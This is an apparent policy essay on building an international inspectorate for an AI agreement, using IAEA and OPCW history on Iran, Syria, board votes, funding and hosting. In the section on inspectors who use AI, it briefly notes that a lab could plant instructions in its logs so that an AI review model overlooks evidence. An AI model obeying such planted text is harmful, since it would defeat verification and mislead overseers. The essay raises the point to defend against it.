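Iran accuses the IAEA of "politically influenced reporting". It also says it suspended cooperation because the agency failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi did tell the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law and should never happen, but Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States by name. Its complaint is understandable, since the agency has repeatedly criticised Iran by name, though an inspectorate that passes judgement on wars may find it harder to work with every side.

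The evidence that the agency got its facts wrong is much weaker. The uranium traces and Iran's failure to explain them date from before the war. Early in the bombing, Grossi said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, which someone working for Israel would have been unlikely to say. The Board, however, consists of governments, and four Western ones drafted the recent resolutions. Iran therefore has good reason to call those votes political, but that doesn't make the inspectors' findings false.

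By November 2026, the only Iranian facility IAEA inspectors had seen since the latest war began was the Bushehr power plant. The agency estimates that before the 2025 strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. At the Board's meeting that month, the four Western governments demanded immediate access. Iran, Russia and China had said the day before that full inspections would have to wait until attacks and threats ended and there were guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

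Inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but they can't easily tell whether its leaders have decided to make a bomb. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. The leaders' decision was what mattered most to Israel, but the agency could not determine it even at its best, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about it.

### The director-general who lost his job

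José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have let OPCW inspectors into the country.

In early 2002 the United States, which paid over a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), demanded that its director-general, José Bustani, resign. It accused him of poor management and reckless initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was that successful inspections in Iraq would have weakened the case for war. An American motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special meeting of all the members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions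 didn't count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the countries taking part had voted for it.

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials would be exposed to political pressure if governments could remove the head of an organisation whenever they liked. It awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but by then another director-general had replaced him and the United States had invaded Iraq.

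No one can know whether Bustani could have brought Iraq into the convention, or whether that would have changed anything. His management may also have had faults. But the ruling came 15 months too late to protect him, and his successors could see what had happened to him.

### Syria and the power to name a culprit

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation removed them from the country by June 2014, a remarkable achievement during a civil war, but Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued.

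The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a fact-finding mission to investigate reported chemical attacks in Syria. It could determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team that could name those responsible. The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks, including one with sarin in April 2017, and blamed the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which ended in November 2017.

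Other governments got around the veto in June 2018, when the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In April 2020 its new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Wasil and colleagues, who trace the case up to 2024, describe it as largely unresolved, because Russia could still block any serious penalty in the Security Council. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, OPCW experts were able to return and look for what it had hidden.

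The OPCW's most damaging dispute concerned an attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed 43 people. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors reached the site. In March 2019 the fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack had involved a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. A leaked document then showed that an OPCW engineer thought two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from aircraft. A second inspector complained that managers had removed important doubts from an earlier draft.

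The OPCW's leaders replied that neither man had seen all the evidence, and that both had broken confidentiality rules. Russia and Syria presented the leaks as proof of a cover-up. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak to the Security Council in support of the dissenters, but Western members blocked him in a vote. The investigation team re-examined the case and in January 2023 blamed a Syrian air force helicopter. It found no convincing evidence for the theory that the attack was staged.

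The second investigation makes it likely that the main conclusion was right, but the OPCW handled the dissent badly. If it had published the engineer's analysis along with its reasons for rejecting it, readers could have compared the two, and a leak would have revealed much less. Instead, the OPCW spent several years defending its honesty, which helped anyone who wanted to ignore its findings.

Russia has faced fewer consequences than Syria. It lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election but remains a member. When the United States accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official inspection, according to Wasil and colleagues. Any member could have asked for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but no government did so in the convention's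 first 25 years.

### Three kinds of failure

These cases went wrong in different ways. An inspectorate can miss a breach, it can be biased or not independent enough to look impartial, or it can report the truth to governments that lack the political will to act on it.

| Case | Kind of failure | Could better design have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Detection | Largely, by looking beyond declared sites |
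| Iran before 2002 | Detection | Partly, with wider access |
| UNSCOM and the spies | Impartiality | Largely, with its own staff and equipment |
| Bustani's dismissal | Impartiality | Partly, with firm grounds for removal and a faster appeal |
| Douma | Impartiality, though disputed | Largely, by publishing dissent |
| Iraq in 2003 | Political will | Hardly |
| US withdrawal from the Iran deal | Political will | Hardly |
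| Russian vetoes over Syria | Political will | Partly, by moving decisions elsewhere |

Using intelligence from governments can help inspectors find violations, but it can also damage their reputation. The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme partly because it didn't use such intelligence, while UNSCOM ruined its reputation by working too closely with the governments that supplied it. Blix's rule that inspectors should accept intelligence from governments but not give them any in return avoids most of the danger. Governments can still pass on false or selective information, as the Niger documents showed. In that case, the IAEA examined the documents itself and consulted outside experts. An AI inspectorate would likewise need enough skilled staff to check a tip before acting on it.

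Good design can only partly make up for a lack of political will. To guard against vetoes, the 2015 Iran deal let any participant bring back the old UN sanctions by objecting to a breach, after which only a new resolution could stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows the limits of a procedure that great powers reject. The Syrian case is a little more encouraging, because a large majority of the OPCW members that voted restored a power that one country had blocked.

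*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) concludes from Iran, Syria and Russia that inspectors provide valuable information but can't replace the support of national governments. The record supports this, though it probably makes inspection look worse than it is. Historians are drawn to crises, the IAEA's routine visits to well over a hundred countries rarely make the news, and nobody can count the governments that decided not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them.

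### How far the nuclear and chemical cases apply to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many point out that, unlike nuclear technology, AI is software, changes faster and belongs mostly to private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is informative. This is a sensible defence, but it requires examining each difference separately.

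Speed is the most worrying difference. The IAEA took about six years from first questioning Iran about undeclared sites to making a formal finding, and its Board took another 15 months to report it to the Security Council. The OPCW took nearly five years to say who was responsible for the Douma attack. These delays did less harm than they might have, because enriching uranium and building a bomb also take time. An AI developer with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run in days, so a host that worked at the IAEA's pace would mostly document violations after they were complete. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes might take only hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows.

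The OPCW already inspects private chemical plants, so private ownership need not prevent inspection of AI labs. Chemical companies helped to design the OPCW's rules, partly to protect their trade secrets. But a company that makes paint or pesticides loses little when a treaty bans nerve gas. A frontier lab would have to accept limits on its main product, and its investors and staff would have much more reason to resist. A treaty also binds governments rather than companies, so each government would need domestic laws requiring its labs to admit inspectors.

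Copying causes a deeper problem, because nuclear inspection relies on accounting. Uranium can't be in two places at once, so if inspectors get back into Iran, they can weigh what they find and work out how much is missing. A model is a file, so if inspectors lose sight of a data centre for one afternoon, somebody could copy the model's weights without changing the original. No later inspection of that site could show that a copy existed elsewhere. Chips are more like uranium, since people can count them but can't duplicate them, and anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Brundage even thinks chip supplies are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, since one Taiwanese company and one Dutch company dominate the key steps.

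The politics also differ. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but governments still disagree about what advanced AI might do. Even agreement about the danger wasn't enough in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve America's lead. In their view, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop anyone else from getting them. The United States and China have not reached that point with AI, and China would probably see an agreement that locked in an American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan.

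## Rules for votes, money, staff and access

A government can try to influence an inspectorate by packing its governing board, withholding dues, forcing out its head, placing its own people on the staff or keeping inspectors out of a building. The treaty that founds a host organisation can make each of these harder, but every safeguard disadvantages someone, and the rivals will judge each rule by who gains from it.

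The two most useful models are the IAEA's Statute, which governments agreed in 1956, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, which created the OPCW in the 1990s:

| Choice | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 35 countries, 13 of them with seats for advanced nuclear technology | 41 countries, 16 of them normally with seats for their large chemical industries |
| Majority needed to find a breach | More than half of the votes cast | Two-thirds of the whole Council |
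| Head's term | Four years, with no limit on further terms | Four years, renewable once |
| Dues | Based on the UN's scale | Based on the UN's scale |
| Access | Sites that an agreement covers | Declared sites, and any other place after a challenge |
| Changing the main text | Two-thirds of members must accept | A single vote against is enough to block |

### Who gets a seat

Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board picks the ten members with the most advanced nuclear technology, then adds the leading country from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. According to Wasil and colleagues, this fills 13 seats. All the members elect the other 22 by region for two-year terms. The major nuclear powers can therefore count on keeping their seats, while most other countries have to take turns. This is unequal, but the major powers might not have joined on any other terms.

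Regional groups fill every seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. A country with a large chemical industry has a strong claim to a seat but no guarantee of one, so Russia was able to lose its seat in 2023. Elections give members a mild way to punish a country that breaks the rules, but a great power that is voted out may lose interest in the organisation.

Both methods would need changes to suit an AI agreement. If seats went to the countries with the most advanced AI and chip industries, the United States and China would come first, followed mostly by American allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so China would be outnumbered. Trager and colleagues would give seats to countries with frontier labs, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. The experts would improve the discussion, though governments might suspect them of taking instructions from their home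 countries. The experts could attend and speak without a vote.

### From an inspector's report to a finding

An IAEA inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees there is a breach, it must tell the country to correct it, and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does nothing, the Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of any material the agency supplied. The full membership can also suspend the country's rights by a two-thirds vote.

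The best feature of this procedure is that the Director General can't withhold a report. Its main weakness is that it has no deadlines. When the Board found Iran in breach in June 2025, it put off deciding when to report to the Security Council, and 15 months passed.

The OPCW needs a much larger majority than the IAEA, two-thirds of its whole council, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under that rule, 24 of the IAEA Board's 35 members would have had to vote against Iran. The 2025 finding got 19 votes (MyJoyOnline) and the 2026 referral got 23 (The Express Tribune, 2026), so both would have failed even though only three countries opposed each. Many countries would rather abstain than offend either side, which helps the accuser under the IAEA's rule and the accused under the OPCW's. But a finding that does win two-thirds of the whole council is harder to dismiss as one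 bloc's opinion.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Director-General must notify the member being inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the member that requested the inspection nor the member being inspected may vote.

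Blocking the inspection takes three-quarters of the 41 votes, which is 31. If both countries in the dispute have seats, those 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to vote against it. The accused country therefore has to find that majority overnight to stop the inspection, whereas normally the accuser would need a majority to start one.

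Yet no government has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably because doing so is risky. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or reveal what a satellite can do. The target is allowed to cover equipment unrelated to the convention, and can keep inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and should help to pay for the visit.

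Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival is cheating, and thinks inspectors would find proof of a real breach half the time. The chance of finding proof is then 40%. Requesting an inspection makes sense only if the benefit to the accuser of finding proof is at least 1.5 times the harm to it of finding none.

Governments also have gentler options, such as demanding that a suspect explain itself within ten days. The longer nobody uses the right, the more hostile the first request will look. The right may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

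An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine, so that requesting one would no longer be an accusation. Each rival might get six visits a year, which would expire if unused, and the host might choose a few more sites by lot. The rivals would give up some privacy every year, even when neither suspected anything. Inspectors would also need access sooner than the 108 hours (four and a half days) allowed under the chemical convention, because a forbidden training run may take only four days.

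### The head's job and the organisation's money

An IAEA head can serve any number of terms, and so may always have reelection in mind. The OPCW's two-term limit removes that concern only in the second term. A single term of six or seven years would remove it altogether, and great powers would lose one of their easiest ways to influence the head, the promise of support for reappointment. The drawback is that members might be stuck with a poor head for longer.

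Neither founding text explains how to dismiss the organisation's head. The OPCW removed José Bustani with 48 votes, but a two-thirds majority of the countries taking part would have needed 66. Outside judges ruled on his dismissal 15 months after the vote. An AI agreement should require a two-thirds majority of the countries taking part, list the permitted grounds for dismissal, such as fraud or incapacity, and have outside judges rule before the vote.

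Both rivals would have to accept the host organisation's head from the start, since otherwise one would distrust every report. To avoid a deadlock, they could take turns striking names from an agreed list until one remained, as parties often do when choosing an arbitrator. This method favours candidates whom neither side strongly dislikes, and they may not be the boldest.

On the current UN scale, the United States and China would together pay about 42% of the host's budget. At both existing bodies, a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years' dues, so a large payer can leave a large gap in the budget before it suffers any penalty. A reserve worth 84% of a year's spending would cover the missing dues if both countries stopped paying for two years. Other members would have to contribute much of that reserve in advance.

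Other ways to raise money each have their own problem. If the two rivals each paid half, neither could complain of unfairness, but either could halve the budget by withholding its share. A fee on every advanced chip would bring in money without an annual vote, but the host would profit from sales that it might have to recommend limiting. An AI host could also accept voluntary contributions, as the IAEA does, provided that no donor could pay specifically for inspections of its rival.

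### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

Both texts put competence and integrity first in recruitment and ask for staff from many countries. IAEA recruiters must also consider how much each member contributes, which helps rich countries to place their citizens. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them, but neither text sets a penalty for breaking that promise.

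An AI inspectorate would have a harder time recruiting than either body. Few people outside the leading companies have trained or tested a frontier model, and those companies pay far more than international organisations do. The cheapest solution is to borrow experts from governments, but this is how UNSCOM let spies in. Experts borrowed from the labs would have current knowledge, but they would expect to go back to those labs.

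The host could instead pay industry salaries. At an illustrative $1 million each, 200 specialists would cost $200 million a year, about the price of 6,400 H100 chips in 2025. Rival superpowers can easily afford that. Their diplomats may object to paying an inspector several times what an ambassador earns, but the host wouldn't need many specialists, since ordinary technicians can count chips and check seals. In return for their salaries, the specialists could agree not to work for a lab for two years after leaving, with the host paying them for part of that time.

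Even well-paid experts are exposed to pressure from their home country if, for example, they have family in Beijing or hope to work for the Pentagon. One safeguard is to use three assessors for every important assessment, as for secret records, and to let any of them attach a dissent.

### Secrets and access

IAEA staff must not disclose industrial secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because the OPCW may request only the information it needs and must inspect as unintrusively as the job allows. Collecting less reduces the risk of leaks, but it also helps a cheat, who can argue that almost any awkward document is unnecessary.

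Staff of both bodies have legal immunity for their official work. Without it, a government could prosecute an inspector for an unwelcome report. But immunity might also protect an inspector who sold a lab's algorithms. An AI agreement could therefore require the host to waive immunity if an independent tribunal found good evidence of a leak. Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier labs' technology, so the waiver would also have to cover leaks to the inspector's own government.

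At sites covered by an agreement, the IAEA's Statute lets inspectors go to all relevant places at any time, see the data and talk to the people who work there. But the agency must consult the country about which inspectors to send, and a country that objected to enough of them could delay a visit without refusing it. The AI rivals could approve a pool of inspectors once a year and let the host choose from it. They should also agree on one list of the records and people that inspectors may see in both countries.

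### Do rules on paper protect anybody?

*Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, gives a reason to doubt it. Lall compared 53 international organisations using ratings that the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments published between 2008 and 2013. Most of the ratings covered whether an organisation met its goals, spent money well and answered to the people it served.

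Lall then measured each organisation's autonomy in two ways. For autonomy on paper, he read its founding documents and procedures. For autonomy in practice, he surveyed the heads of the organisations and studied their accounts. Both measures awarded up to one point for each of six features:

- The staff propose new policies.
- The staff draft the budget.
- The staff prepare the governing body's agenda.
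- The governing body decides by majority vote instead of unanimity.
- Some contributions come from donors other than states.
- The organisation earns some income of its own.

Autonomy on paper and autonomy in practice were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.35, which could have arisen by chance. Organisations with more autonomy in practice performed better in five of Lall's six main tests. On average, one extra point of autonomy in practice went with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Autonomy on paper had no reliable connection with performance in any of the six tests. For example, the UN's two main food bodies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, have similar memberships, governing bodies and numbers of staff, but the first was among the best performers and the second among the worst.

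Lall thinks the main danger comes from governments, which create an organisation for a shared purpose and later interfere with it for their own ends. This contradicts an older view that international officials do the most damage by pursuing bigger budgets and more influence. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) extends the research to 54 institutions and adds detailed case studies. Lall argues that officials gain independence by working closely with outside partners, such as charities and businesses, and by doing work that governments find hard to monitor. The partners have a stake in the organisation, so they lobby for it, sometimes help fund it, and publicise government interference.

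This evidence is valuable, but it doesn't apply directly to an AI inspectorate. More than three-quarters of the 53 organisations worked on development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health, where they would rarely have to accuse a great power of cheating. The causation could also run the other way, if governments interfere less with organisations that already perform well. The raters were all rich Western countries, although their ratings agreed moderately well with surveys that included developing countries. Organisations also score higher on Lall's index if they receive money from sources other than governments, but for an AI host, much of that money would probably come from the companies it inspects.

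An AI host's independence may depend on its allies as well as its rules. Those allies could include scientists, journalists, insurers and countries that fear being left out. They can sue, lobby and publish in the United States but mostly can't in China, so they would protect the host better against Washington than against Beijing. The difficulty of the host's work would also protect it less than Lall's theory suggests, because both rivals employ plenty of people who understand AI.

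Formal rules may matter more for an inspectorate than Lall's results imply. His index doesn't cover automatic steps, such as the duty to pass an inspector's report to the Board. Governments can quietly pressure a budget committee, but they would have to break the rule openly to stop a report that everyone expects. The host's allies could then object to a specific violation, so rules and alliances are likely to work better together than alone.

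### Keeping thresholds up to date

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for changing the main text and a faster one for changing technical lists. In the faster procedure, the Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the recommendation passes if no member objects within the next 90 days. The change normally takes effect 180 days after that, so the whole process takes about a year. If a member objects, the members vote on the change at their next conference.

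In practice it has been slower. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed one change in October 2018, according to a document published by the Government of Canada. The members adopted it in November 2019, along with a Russian proposal, and China Daily reports that these were the first changes to the list in the convention's history. They took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the three countries made their proposal. If the estimated threefold yearly improvement in training methods continued, a cap that took this long to change would become about six times looser in that time. Changing an agreement's main text can take far longer. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its Board, and a 2024 copy of the Statute still marks the amendment as not in force.

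For AI, the rivals could agree a formula in advance. A cap that fell by 24% every three months would match an estimated threefold improvement each year. If the true improvement was only twofold, the cap would be 2.25 times too strict after two years, and if it was fivefold, the cap would be about 2.8 times too loose. A technical panel with members from both countries could measure the improvement every six months and correct the formula. Either government could appeal, but the new figure would apply in the meantime, so neither could gain by stalling.

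This favours caution, and it would hurt a lab that had planned a large run around the old cap. A month's notice would help, although some labs might use the month to rush runs through. The rivals should leave the rules on inspections and secrecy out of the fast procedure, because few governments will let inspectors into their data centres if the terms can change within months. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its challenge-inspection rules and much of its confidentiality annex from its own fast procedure.

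### Inspectors who use AI

AI tools could make up for some of the shortage of experts. A model can process a month of data-centre logs in an afternoon, but the best models come from the companies that the host would inspect. China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept a finding that relied on the other's model. The host could use one model from each country, run both on its own isolated computers, and have staff examine any record that either model flagged.

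Staff would still have to make the findings themselves. If a lab hands over 100,000 records and has falsified 20 of them, a model that catches 19 of these but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag about 1,019 records, fewer than one in fifty of which will be falsified. The lab could also hide instructions in its logs that tell the model to ignore something. And a model that works better in English than in Chinese might wrongly flag more records from one country than from the other, which would break the rule of one standard of evidence. Before relying on a model, the host should give it the same records in both languages and compare the results.

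### The veto

A veto over findings would let the United States and China each block any finding that it had breached the agreement, but without a veto, one or both may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues accept the veto in their draft treaty, partly because an agreement is easier to adapt when few governments have to approve a change. That is true when both governments want the change. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, every member must agree, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists.

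Great powers sometimes join organisations whose governing bodies give them no veto, as the United States, Russia and China have done with the IAEA and the OPCW. They gave up less than this suggests, because the IAEA doesn't inspect their weapons and both organisations send their most serious cases to the Security Council, where all three have a veto. An AI host's most important findings, by contrast, would be about the United States and China themselves.

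The two governments have a strong claim to a veto over new obligations and changes to the main text, because nobody should be able to bind them to terms they never accepted. They don't need one over inspections, the release of facts or the judgement that a breach occurred, as long as each remains free to decide how to respond. Losing a vote on these decisions would embarrass a government and might free its rival to retaliate, but it wouldn't oblige the government to do anything. Both might still insist on a veto over these decisions, and an honest government could do so because it feared a biased board.

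### One board and two accusations

A board could have 11 seats. The United States and China would each hold one and name three other countries, and they would choose the last three together. If one accused the other, neither would vote, as in a challenge inspection. The inspectors' report would go to every member before the vote, and no majority could keep the report from them.

In a hypothetical case, inspectors report that a data centre in Guizhou ran for five weeks longer than China declared, and that somebody had broken several seals. China replies that technicians were replacing faulty machines. The three countries the United States named vote for a breach and the three China named vote against, so the three chosen jointly must decide. A year later, inspectors find the same thing in Virginia, and each bloc votes the other way.

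Now suppose that, on this evidence, each of the jointly chosen countries has a 90% chance of voting against China but only a 70% chance of voting against the United States, because it relies on American chips. On much weaker evidence, each would vote for a breach 20% of the time, whoever stood accused. If they decide separately, the results are:

| Rule | Finding against China | Finding against the United States | Finding on weak evidence |
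|---|---|---|---|
| Either rival can veto | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six votes out of nine | 73% | 34% | 1% |
| Five votes out of nine | 97% | 78% | 10% |

Requiring six votes turns a modest reluctance to vote against the United States into a large bias. All three of the jointly chosen countries have to agree, so China is more than twice as likely as the United States to lose on identical evidence. With five votes, only two of the three have to agree, and the gap is much smaller. A secret ballot might reduce it further by protecting small countries from punishment. If it raised each one's chance of voting against the United States from 70% to 85%, the chance of a five-vote finding would rise from 78% to 94%. But a secret ballot would also prevent anyone from holding an individual country to account for its vote.

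If either vote fails, the accuser can still show the report to its allies and ask for another inspection. Three votes should be enough to approve one, because a needless visit does little harm. Each rival could then rely on the three countries it named for those votes, though the agreement would have to limit how often it did so.

Five votes is the better rule when a finding triggers no automatic penalty. If sanctions followed automatically, a 10% chance of condemning a country on weak evidence would be too high, so the board should require six votes despite the bias.

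## Where the organisation could be housed

A host needs a legal founder, a seat and somebody to pay for it. These settle who can join, how soon the inspectors can start and which government can put pressure on them. The main candidates are a new UN agency, an existing one, a body with its own treaty, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai, the network of government institutes that test AI, and a private organisation in a neutral country. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

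| Home | Acceptable to both rivals? | Technical skill | Speed | Legal power to inspect | Protection from seat state and funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New UN agency | China probably, the US not now | None yet | Years | Strong with a treaty, otherwise weak | Fair |
| Existing UN agency | Both already belong | Low for frontier AI | About a year for light work | None over AI | Fair |
| Independent treaty body | Yes, if they write the treaty | None yet | Months to years | Strong | Potentially good |
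| WAICO | China only | Unproven | Already exists | None | Weak against China |
| Safety institutes | China is outside | High | Months | Only what national law gives | Weak, as each serves a government |
| Private body | Possibly | Could hire it | Months | None without a treaty | Depends on donors |

### What 22 leaders asked the UN to explore

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international control of the most advanced AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating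 an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The Call's wording is cautious. A government can explore an institution without creating one, and an institution could "enable" verification by approving equipment without sending inspectors. The signatories don't mention compliance judgements or penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call isn't binding and defines no thresholds.

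Representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so one more may have joined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch, nor did Japan and South Korea, which have important chip industries. The Netherlands, which decides where ASML may sell its chipmaking machines, did sign.

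France and Britain have since worked with some of the signatories. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to back the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the earlier Call and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten companies back it. OpenAI and Anthropic are among them, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau said that he agreed with the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

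Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers said their countries' AI institutes would share testing methods, and that they would talk more about international governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal duties. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 1 December, several EU ministers called for stronger cooperation, and Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The idea is gaining supporters, but none of these steps provides a charter, a budget or a headquarters for an organisation.

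### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which carries out inspections. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits and publish a yearly summary without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss what to do, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

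After the attack on Hugging Face, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, then invited experts from frontier labs and safety institutes to contribute to its work, according to elbalad.news. The panel could advise on where to set a threshold, and many countries would trust it more than one government's scientists. But it depends on published research and on what people choose to tell it, and it would need a right of entry to inspect a data centre. Giving it that right might be a mistake, because researchers would probably speak less freely to scientists who might later accuse their country.

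A separate UN inspectorate could come into being in one of three ways:

- **A General Assembly resolution.** A majority could pass one quickly, but it couldn't oblige any country to admit inspectors.
- **A Security Council resolution.** This could bind every country, as it bound Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto it.
- **A treaty.** This binds only the countries that join, but it can give inspectors whatever access those countries accept.

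Inspectors will enter American and Chinese data centres only under an agreement that both governments have accepted. A link to the UN then adds some legitimacy, but little power over either country, because both have vetoes in the Security Council.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, and Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A later president might disagree, but New York would still be a poor seat because the United States could refuse a visa to a Chinese inspector. In 1988 it refused one to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly had to move to Geneva to hear him.

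Using an existing UN agency would save the work of founding one. The International Telecommunication Union in Geneva, which sets technical standards for communications, has both rivals as members and organises conferences on AI. But its standards are voluntary, and its staff don't test frontier models. The IAEA has experienced inspectors, but its Statute covers atomic energy and is very hard to amend. The International Civil Aviation Organization is closer to what Trager and colleagues have in mind, since it audits governments' safety supervision rather than airlines. Any of these agencies could probably collect incident reports within a year or so if its members agreed. But the agency would need a new treaty and new experts to inspect data centres, which removes most of the advantage of using an existing agency.

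### A body with its own treaty

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is independent, with its own treaty, members and budget. It cooperates with the UN but does not take orders from it. An independent host for an AI agreement could start with two members and admit others later. Its founders could write whatever safeguards they wanted for voting, funding and staffing into its treaty, so this option offers the best protection in theory.

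Two governments that want a joint inspectorate can evidently create one by treaty in months. Argentina and Brazil signed the agreement that created theirs in July 1991 and brought it into force that December. The usual objection to treaties is that they take too long, and some have taken years. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into existence three and a half years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from signature to entry into force, after a much longer negotiation. Most of the delay comes from the number of governments and how far apart their positions are at the start. A new inspectorate would still need time to recruit staff and test equipment.

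### Two bodies with a patron

Twenty-nine founding states established the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 by signing its agreement in Shanghai. It is open to every sovereign state. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* relays a Chinese research institute's description of WAICO's three functions: coordinating rules for classifying the risks of large models and making algorithms transparent, running a fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, and helping members detect deepfakes and respond to AI attacks that cross borders.

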